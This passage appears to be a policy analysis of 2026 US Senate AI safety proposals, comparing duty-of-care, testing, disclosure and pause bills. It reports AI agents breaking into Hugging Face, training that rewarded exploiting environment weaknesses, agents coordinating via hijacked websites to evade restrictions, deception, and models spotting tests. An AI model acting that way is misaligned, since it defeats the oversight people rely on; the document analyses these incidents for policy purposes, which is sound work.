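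Thune still wanted a "light touch". Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) reported him saying so in June 2025, when Cruz, too, was interested only in light-touch rules. The phrase is an odd description of a bill that would let the government stop a company from releasing a product, unless "light" refers to how few companies and risks the bill would cover. For those companies, the draft would have been stricter than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

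### The case for the limit

The best argument for singling out catastrophes is that ordinary law cannot handle them, though it handles most other harms tolerably well. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful. But once the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, making it still larger gives the company no further reason for care, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. US agencies value a life saved at somewhat over $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. At $10 million each, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, about five times the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic was hoping for. A court also cannot undo a pandemic, so a government that wants to prevent one has to act before the harm occurs.

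Thune also said Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in ...". That promises too much, because safety reviews take time and companies earn nothing from a blocked model. But under a narrow bill, these burdens would fall on a few very rich companies. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, or a hospital that uses one, would have no new duties. A narrow bill would also let the government's scarce experts concentrate on a few models.

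The draft's narrow scope also made it easier to win votes. A Republican who opposes regulating AI in general may still support rules against a model that helps someone build a nuclear weapon. The draft would override state laws only on the risks it lists, so a short list would leave more state law in place, which mattered to Democrats.

The difficulty is deciding which risks the bill should cover. The version in Cruz's post would leave out much of what the Anthropic researchers had warned about, even though their warnings had given the bill momentum. Biological and nuclear threats mainly involve people misusing a model, whereas Coxon and Hubinger were worried about AI systems that nobody controls. Klobuchar's phrase "greatest risks" would cover loss of control. A Senate aide told Rozen that the bill would override state laws on some risks and gave nuclear and biological weapons only as examples,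 so the negotiators may have had a longer list in mind.

A second problem is that small incidents may reveal a fault before it causes a catastrophe. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and a much more capable model with the same tendency could do far more damage. But the breach killed nobody, and a company could argue that it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A duty restricted to the gravest harms would therefore have to include looking for early signs of them. KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026), a local radio report from 19 September, describes a requirement for developers to assess and report serious risks as well as take steps against them, which suggests that the negotiators had thought of this.

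### The terms that Reuters reported

Almost everything known about the draft's contents comes from two Reuters stories, published on 11 September and a few days later. Reuters relied on unnamed Senate aides, lobbyists and another person familiar with the talks. The senators had not released the text, although AI companies and advocacy groups were sending comments on it to Senate staff. The terms below were still under negotiation in mid-September and may differ from those in any bill the senators introduced.

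The bill would apply to the models with the most advanced capabilities. This approach is called capability-based regulation because the rules depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. Rozen names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. Neither story explains how the bill would decide which models qualify. Legislators can base the decision on the computing power used in training, scores on tests of dangerous skills, or the developer's revenue, as Lieu and Moran did in their kill switch bill. A revenue threshold is easy to check but would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Test scores come closer to measuring what the senators cared about, but someone has to run the tests to find out whether the law applies.

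Developers of these models would owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. According to the first Reuters story, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to the second, which Ya Libnan republished as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they would have to show that they are taking reasonable precautions. The two accounts are compatible, but the second is more demanding because a company could have the right goal and still take poor precautions.

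Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", and much of the bill's effect would depend on that word. One well-known test in American negligence law comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L* (*B* < *P* × *L*). Past records give a fair idea of *P* and *L* for car accidents, but there are no such records for an AI-assisted pandemic.

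Suppose an attack would kill a million people, which again makes *L* $10 trillion. If releasing a model raises the chance of the attack by one in a million, a developer would have to take any precaution that removed the added risk for less than $10 million. If the model raises the chance by one in ten thousand, the limit is $1 billion. Delaying a major model by several weeks could be excessive on the first estimate and plainly required on the second. Experts disagree about AI risk by more than a factor of a hundred, so negotiators could agree on the words "duty of care" and still expect them to require very different precautions.

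Leaving "reasonable" undefined has some merit, because a statute that listed the required tests would soon be out of date. A duty to be reasonable becomes stricter as developers learn more about the dangers and how to reduce them. But either the Commerce Department would have to define the word through detailed rules or judges would have to do so through individual cases. Developers would want to know which before they released anything.

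The commerce secretary would enforce the duty, at least in part. According to Ya Libnan's copy of the story, the secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test the company's products. This would differ considerably from ordinary negligence law, where a court usually examines a company's precautions only after someone has been harmed. It would also change the position of CAISI, which can examine models only when their developers agree. Neither Reuters story mentions a penalty for a company that refused to provide proof or provided inadequate proof. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing.

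The strongest power would let the government block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or in what form, including whether officials would need a judge's order to block a model. If officials could act on their own, the model would stay off the market while the company argued its case, perhaps for months. If they needed a judge's order, the company could release the model unless they persuaded the judge in time. The reported right to "challenge that decision" fits the first arrangement better.

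OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype behind much of the Hugging Face breach, so a power over releases would not by itself have covered it. The duty of care might have applied if the final text counted a model under development as one of the company's "products".

Finally, the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks posed by AI models. One aide's examples included using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are the most exposed because they deal with catastrophic risks, while state laws on other uses of AI would presumably survive. Reuters did not report whether the override would wait until the federal rules were working. If it took effect first, there would be a period with no binding rules on these risks.

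| Part of the draft | What Reuters reported in September | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with the most advanced capabilities | The threshold |
| Duty of care | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks | The meaning of "reasonable" and the full list of risks |
| Proof and audits | Commerce secretary could request proof and send auditors | Penalties for non-compliance |
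| Blocking a release | Government could block certain unsafe models | How much power, and in what form |
| Court challenge | Company could contest the decision in federal court | Whether the model stays blocked during the case |
| State laws | No enforcement on certain risks | Which laws, and from when |

### The draft's origins and the dispute with Anthropic

Aides told Roll Call that the draft built on a bill on AI innovation and accountability that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Thune had chaired the Commerce Committee before he joined the Senate leadership, and he knew the subject better than most of his colleagues.

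In June 2026 Cruz planned a committee markup for July but did not indicate which proposals it would include, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026). Another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, was then working with the White House on a package that combined AI rules with online protections for children. On 20 July Trump reportedly met Senate Republicans to discuss such a package. The next day, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026).

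Cruz then cancelled a markup scheduled before the August recess. He said he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). He had never said what the July markup would cover, so its cancellation is weak evidence that the catastrophic-risk draft had failed.

A report by Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, offers better evidence of trouble. Its sources said that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of the Punchbowl report, mentions two disputes. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power (an injunction is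 an order to do something or stop doing it). This would presumably have let the department act at any time, including against a model that customers were already using.

Anthropic therefore wanted the bill to be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. It resisted one of the draft's strongest tools, a standing power to halt models. That is awkward for a company known for warning about AI, especially as Hubinger says it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But Anthropic had a reason to distrust such a power. During a standoff with the company, the Trump administration had put export controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and lifted them only around the beginning of July, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A power to halt models can protect the public, but an administration can also use it against a company it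 dislikes. Requiring disclosure carries less of that danger, though it does not stop a release.

The Punchbowl report relied on unnamed sources, and people in a stalled negotiation have a reason to blame someone outside it. Anthropic could not veto a bill, so if its objections were enough to hold up three influential senators, the senators may have had their own doubts about the injunction power.

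### The September talks

Coxon's resignation made the draft more urgent. On 10 September Gold reported that the senators might introduce it as early as the following week. OpenAI had asked Congress the day before for national safety rules, and wanted lawmakers to act before they adjourned.

The optimism lasted about a day. On 11 September Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still thought this bill the most likely to move that year but reported disagreements over how far it should go. Cantwell had voiced her concerns publicly on 9 September. She had given the negotiators feedback but was not part of the talks. Her absence was an obvious weakness because the bill had to pass through the committee on which she led the Democrats.

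Thune and Klobuchar spoke about the bill on the night of Saturday 12 September, and on Monday Thune said that he and Cruz hoped to reintroduce it soon. By Tuesday he was less sure, telling reporters that the bill was the "right approach" but that he would have to see "if it gets any traction". Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, but that the question was whether there would be bipartisan agreement. John Barrasso of Wyoming, who counts votes as the Republican whip, did not expect a solution to be ready for a vote in the short time available. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on Tuesday. Everett and Gold reported that by 16 September the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone.

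Trump was another obstacle. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and said the government already had tremendous power over the companies. Reuters inferred that he would probably not sign a bill with new rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. Thune's remark on 23 September that Trump was not dug in therefore mattered to the bill's prospects. But it was one ally's reading, and Trump had said the opposite in public.

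On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold for their article *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). He said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. It was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

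The standstill probably had more than one cause. The extent of the government's power to block a model was still unsettled on 11 September, and Cantwell wanted stronger testing. These disagreements were harder to resolve because the Senate was about to leave until November. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with Trump on the same day as the standstill. The accord came too late to have caused the breakdown, but it gave Republicans who preferred self-regulation an example to cite. Republican senators had also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

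### After the election

The election on 3 November changed the position of all three negotiators. Klobuchar won the governorship of Minnesota with about 55% of the vote and will leave the Senate in January. Either she or the outgoing governor, Tim Walz, will choose her replacement, depending on when she resigns, as Skinner (2026) explains in *Amy Klobuchar exits Senate*. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, so Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will lose the Commerce chair. Cantwell, who published her own framework in October, is next in line to chair the committee.

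The lame-duck session that Cruz had mentioned was his last chance to hold a markup as chair. By early December there was no public sign that the senators had introduced the bill, released its text or scheduled a markup. The Senate was due to finish for the year on 18 December, so even a quick markup would have left very little time for the Senate to vote and the House to pass the same text.

Senate Democrats had by then turned to the next Congress. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, rivals for majority leader, complaining that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI. Hickenlooper (2026) wanted the next leader to have a plan on the first day and proposed a select committee on AI. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Democrats debating how to set up guardrails fast.

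Van Hollen, a Maryland senator, answered with a plan that would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Like the stalled draft, the plan would hold developers responsible for preventing harm and have someone else check their work. Both Van Hollen and Hickenlooper went beyond the narrow limit that Cruz and Thune had insisted on. Van Hollen's plan also covers data centres, export controls and the AI industry's finances, and Hickenlooper wants senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement.

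Democrats may have to return to something like the Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 seats, so even if they all voted together, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Trump would still have to sign the bill, unless 67 senators and two-thirds of the House voted to override his veto.

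## Hawley, Blumenthal and Cantwell on government testing

The Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft would have let the commerce secretary send auditors to test a company's models, but Reuters did not report that it would require the secretary to do so. Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Maria Cantwell wanted testing to be compulsory, with government experts heavily involved. Hawley and Blumenthal already had a bill to set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Cantwell worked separately and published her own framework in October.

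### The case for government testers

Cantwell argued for federal testing at a Commerce Committee hearing in late July, the week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* quotes her objecting to a "self-certification model" in which "we just have to go fast". She thought protecting the country from biological or nuclear weapons would often take "some of the smartest people within our federal government". Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, a witness at the hearing, agreed: "Government has biologists, it has nuclear weapons experts." Many of them work at the national laboratories, which mostly belong to the Energy Department. Some of these laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons.

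The government's main advantage is knowledge that companies cannot legally obtain. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know whether its answers are right, and much of the relevant physics and engineering is classified. Company staff without security clearances may be unable to tell whether the design in a confident, detailed answer would work.

This argument is weaker for biology, where most of the research is public and companies can hire biologists. It is weakest for loss of control, since many of the leading specialists work for the developers or for small nonprofits such as METR. On Cantwell's side, a Democratic committee aide acknowledged this in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), saying that tests for weapons might need national security expertise, but that a third-party tester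 might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape.

The other argument is that companies decide how hard to look for faults in their own models and have an incentive not to find them, because a company that finds a serious fault has to delay its product while its competitors carry on. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, and they opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

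The summer's incidents partly supported this argument, since OpenAI had let a test continue despite a warning and Google had kept quiet about its model's intrusions. A federal tester would not lose sales by reporting a problem. But governments also have reasons for secrecy, as the White House had just shown by refusing to publish its framework for reviewing models.

Government testers would face the same danger as the companies, as the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 had shown. Moving the tests to a national laboratory would help only if the laboratory were better at containing the models.

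Ramzanali overstated the case in telling Cantwell that AI is the only field in which Americans accept paperwork as the answer to safety and national security concerns on this scale. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration mostly reviews the results. Aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The better argument is that both agencies can refuse approval, whereas CAISI cannot stop the release of an AI model.

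### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, S.2938, on 29 September 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is only a few pages long. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a release from his office, Hawley complained that the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported".

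The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. Only a well-funded developer can do this, so the bill would not affect start-ups and university researchers. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so it can tell whether the law will apply.

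But computing power measures a model's size, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less of it. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after seven years a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with 1/128 as many, or about 8 × 10^23. The new model would be just as dangerous but far below the threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law, which would be about as hard as passing a new bill.

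A developer of a covered system would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the Energy Department any of the following that it needed:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned
- the software that runs it
- detailed information about its training and design

Full access would let federal testers run a model without its safeguards and study its inner workings, as well as prompt it from outside. It would put copies of the country's most valuable AI models in one department, making that department an obvious target for spies. The bill makes the testing classified but has no specific rules for storing the weights or compensating a company if they leak. It also provides no money, though mandatory testing could require many more evaluations than the roughly two a month CAISI had averaged since its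 first agreements with developers.

Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the developer access to the system, whether by selling it, offering it online or releasing it for others to download. The fine for breaking the rules is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

The ban applies only to developers that do not take part in the programme, and a model does not have to pass any test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit their most powerful models for testing before they reach the market, which sounds like an approval process. Under the bill, a developer could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and release it the next day without breaking this law. The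 programme would only recommend precautions, whereas the Cruz draft would let the government block some unsafe releases.

S.2938 also does not define "participate" or set a time limit for the tests. The department could delay a release for months by asking for more material, and a developer could claim to be participating when testing had barely begun. The sponsors could fix this by stating what a developer must complete before release and how long the department has to respond.

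The bill deals somewhat better with unreleased models. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start training a covered system, so the duty to cooperate can begin long before a release. The bill might therefore have covered the prototype behind much of the Hugging Face breach, if it was large enough. OpenAI could have argued that the definition covers only systems meant for "use in interstate or foreign commerce" and that it never intended to sell this one. The bill also has no standing duty to report incidents, so federal officials might not have known to ask about the breach. California, New York and Illinois require such reports, and S.2938 would leave their laws in place because it has no preemption clause.

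Testers would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, deception of human operators, threats to critical infrastructure and foreign enemies' use of a system as a weapon. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that replies in French after a user asks for English would meet this definition. The results would be useful only if testers separated trivial disobedience from serious cases, such as an attempt to disable a shutdown mechanism. The list also includes significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets". A laboratory test cannot measure this damage, because it depends on how millions of people use a model.

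The sponsors intended the programme mainly to inform later laws. It would start within 90 days of enactment, and within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The recommendations would have to cover licensing, certification and monitoring of the computing hardware used for AI, and the secretary would update them every year. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would also propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization", an unusual option for a Republican senator to sponsor. The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

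The sponsors chose in 2025 to start by gathering information, which is sensible when legislators know little about a technology. A year later, companies' agents were breaking into other companies' computers, and a law that produced a report but no power to act on it looked less adequate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, so it had reason to find the bill too weak. But MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's personal view, called the bill "an exciting step" with a handful of small issues and valued it for giving Congress an institution to build on.

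### The request for a vote

S.2938 went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in a letter to hold a vote. They wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts concerning the ability of these agents to wreak havoc", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They added that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

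Hawley described the bill more modestly to reporters. He told Roll Call he was glad the Trump administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". This was a good way to approach Republicans who did not want to defy Trump, since it presented the bill as making an existing practice permanent. But it understated the change. Developers could withdraw from their agreements with CAISI, whereas S.2938 would fine them at least $1 million a day for refusing to cooperate.

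The letter did not produce a vote before Congress left for the election, and there was no public sign of one by early December. Cruz and Thune, the senators best placed to advance the bill, were trying to save their own draft. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled there would be no action on AI before the recess. S.2938 will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

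### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

Hawley could also examine OpenAI without a new law, as chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he told Sam Altman that the subcommittee was opening an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, says that "new, disturbing evidence" prompted the inquiry. The evidence came from OpenAI's technical report of late August.

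Hawley accused OpenAI of being "reckless" for continuing the test after it detected its agents misbehaving, and said the company had "redacted many important details" from its report. He asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with a wide range of documents. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that he wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions. He also asked what would happen if agents broke into banks or utilities, and who is held liable when AI "goes rogue".

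OpenAI had already conceded that it could have acted sooner on earlier warnings, so its response was clearly poor. Recklessness is a more serious charge, because it normally means knowing about a danger and ignoring it. The staff who let the test continue in June knew that a monitor had flagged suspicious activity, but they may not have realised that agents were attacking other companies. Their messages from that time could show what they understood, so Hawley's request for internal communications is more useful than another public account written afterwards. Some redactions may have been justified, since details of an attack can help others repeat it, but OpenAI could show those details to Senate investigators in private.

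Hawley also misreported the researchers' warnings in his letter. According to Axios, he wrote that "three Anthropic researchers" had publicly put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Only Evan Hubinger had given that figure, while Coxon and Samuel Marks had warned of extinction without giving a probability. The error does not weaken Hawley's case about the breach, which rests on OpenAI's own findings.

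Blumenthal wrote to Altman separately the same day, citing new evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate, and reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures (Blumenthal, 2026). He also wrote that changes at OpenAI had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, "even less auditable and more prone to deception". He wanted a reply by 24 September, a week before Hawley's deadline, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

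Both senators objected to the limits on outside investigators. Hawley complained that METR and Redwood Research had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. Axios also described their investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. This is good evidence for compulsory access, because even honest outside experts can miss a problem if the company decides what they see.

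OpenAI did not respond to Axios, but a spokesperson told CyberScoop that the breach was "an important moment for AI safety" and that the company had investigated it extensively and published a detailed report. The statement did not address the charge of recklessness or explain the redactions. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the 16 questions by the deadline. The subcommittee would need a subpoena to compel a reply. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so any further investigation will probably depend on them.

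### Cantwell's framework and her objections to the Cruz draft

Cantwell publicly objected to the general approach of the Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft. Roll Call reported that she opposed a "light-touch" law and would not accept preemption if the federal standard was too weak. On 15 September she said on the Senate floor that her colleagues should "stop with saying the industry can do what it wants". She called for strong federal standards and for "independent testing and real safeguards for the American people".

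The draft would replace some state laws with a duty of care that nobody had yet defined. If courts or officials interpreted that duty leniently, the public could have less protection than before. Cantwell's condition on preemption makes sense for that reason, though it does not specify how strong a federal standard would have to be.

Cantwell called for stricter rules as the year went on. In February she co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would write CAISI into law, have NIST develop voluntary guidelines with companies, and create testing programmes involving the national laboratories, according to Sen. Todd Young's office (2026). Her October framework would replace voluntary guidelines with enforceable standards.

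The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles but no legislative text. NIST would write the standards, and a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Government and independent experts would test models continuously. This ongoing testing is sensible because a developer can change a model after release, and users can connect it to tools the original testers never tried.

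Cantwell's framework differs most clearly from the other proposals in its required audit, which a model would have to pass before release. The Cruz draft would let a company release a model unless the government stepped in, and S.2938 would let a company release a model that did badly in testing as long as the company had cooperated. The audit would make an overlooked danger less likely to reach the public, but a shortage of auditors could also delay safe models.

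Cantwell's standards would cover AI-enabled cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; automated improvement of AI systems; and agents that escape from secure tests. This list is much closer to what Coxon and Hubinger feared than Cruz's reference to biological and nuclear threats. Developers would have to disclose potential risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement". Requiring reports of such self-improvement could reveal dangers inside a company before it had a product to release.

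The framework gives government experts a less exclusive role in testing than Cantwell's remarks in July implied. Federal agencies would set the standards and do some of the testing, but private organisations could do the rest. If developers chose and paid these organisations, the conflict of interest that Cantwell saw in self-certification could return, because a strict tester might lose customers. The framework also leaves penalties for later. The committee aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that the proposals might become more than one bill.

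Cantwell had also looked for Republican support. She wrote to the White House with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, urging officials to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and the growing threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes the letter. The letter does not show that Rounds supports mandatory audits, but Cantwell will need Republicans like him to pass a bill. If she becomes chair of the Commerce Committee in January, as expected, she can schedule a markup of her own proposals and of a reintroduced S.2938.

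### The disclosure bill of 24 September

Four senators proposed a measure that would leave more of the work to the companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Brian Schatz of Hawaii were introducing it on 24 September with Republicans Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma. Under the measure, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

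The proposal probably grew out of letters that the same senators sent to AI companies in December 2025. Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the companion chatbot makers Character.AI and Luka among the recipients. The senators wanted to know more about chatbots' risks to users after reports that some chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves. They argued that fuller disclosure "enables third-party evaluators to assess a model's risks", according to Sen. Katie Britt's office.

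The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, but a company can often avoid making a false statement by saying nothing. A duty to disclose would remove that option. Google, for example, said nothing about its model's three intrusions, though a disclosure law would have helped in that case only if it covered incidents during testing.

Disclosure cannot replace testing, because a company cannot reveal a danger it has not found. The FTC also has no nuclear weapons scientists to check a company's reassurances. But disclosure costs companies much less than an audit before every release, and Anthropic had asked for it in the talks on the Cruz draft. That may have made it easier for two Republicans to sponsor the measure.

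The Senate adjourned six days after the senators announced it. By early December there was no public sign of a committee vote.

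## Sanders's call for a pause, and other senators' calls

Bernie Sanders wanted companies to stop training more capable models, while the proposals from Cruz, Hawley and Cantwell would let them continue if they took precautions or submitted to tests. On 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon's post, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

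Sanders had been working towards a pause for months. In March he introduced S. 4214, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026). In April he brought American and Chinese scientists to the Capitol and told the audience that rich and powerful people were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*.

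### The argument for stopping

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from his office, Sanders said the companies' leaders openly admit that they only partly understand the technology and are losing control of it, and that it was "irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward". The release also quotes the companies' promises. OpenAI and Meta said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their systems safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Each company decides for itself when its promise applies, and none had decided that it did. Sanders thought the summer's breaches showed that the promises did apply. He cited messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other while coordinating to get around the company's restrictions, including "We should obey collective".

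If developers are right that extinction is possible, tests required before release may come too late. By then the developer may have used the model internally for months, and a superintelligent system could do its damage in that time. The test might also miss the danger if the model recognised that it was being tested. Even if the test did reveal a dangerous superintelligence, the developer might not know how to fix it. Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning one. On this view, the only reliable precaution is not to build the system until somebody knows how to make it safe.

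A country that pauses needlessly can start again later, which is impossible after extinction. But delay can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths once it arrived, a one-year pause would result in 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of the eight billion people alive. The pause would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% only has to believe that an extra year would lower it to 9.9%. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% cannot justify the pause this way, because even eliminating that risk would not offset the deaths from delay.

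By the same calculation, if researchers learn nothing during a pause, superintelligence arrives a year later and is just as dangerous. The sponsors' summary of the bill includes a regulator but does not mention money for alignment research, which is a strange omission if the purpose is to gain time.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, while the Senate was in recess, and introduced it on 23 September. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that they introduced it on the earlier date.

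The bill would ban two kinds of system. In their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe the first as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the bill's text defines the first kind somewhat more narrowly, as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

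The difference matters because "match" sets the limit at human level, far below what people usually mean by superintelligence. Astra arguably matched human performance across a broad range of tasks when OpenAI released it, so the summary's wording could ban a product already on sale. The version Stan reported is better, but it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best expert in each field.

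The pause would cover more systems than the ban because it would apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the pause's threshold in under three days, compared with 29 days for the bill's. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25 operations to identify models that it presumes to carry systemic risk. Because the pause would apply to development, it could have stopped work on the unreleased prototype behind much of the Hugging Face breach.

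The pause would begin immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Few federal agencies are fully staffed, so a strict reading could keep the pause going for years. A president who disliked the pause could fill the department with industry allies and approve weak rules within months. Congress could prevent both outcomes by specifying which posts must be filled and which rules must be in place.

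After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of outside experts would advise the department. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a common term for forcing a company to dissolve.

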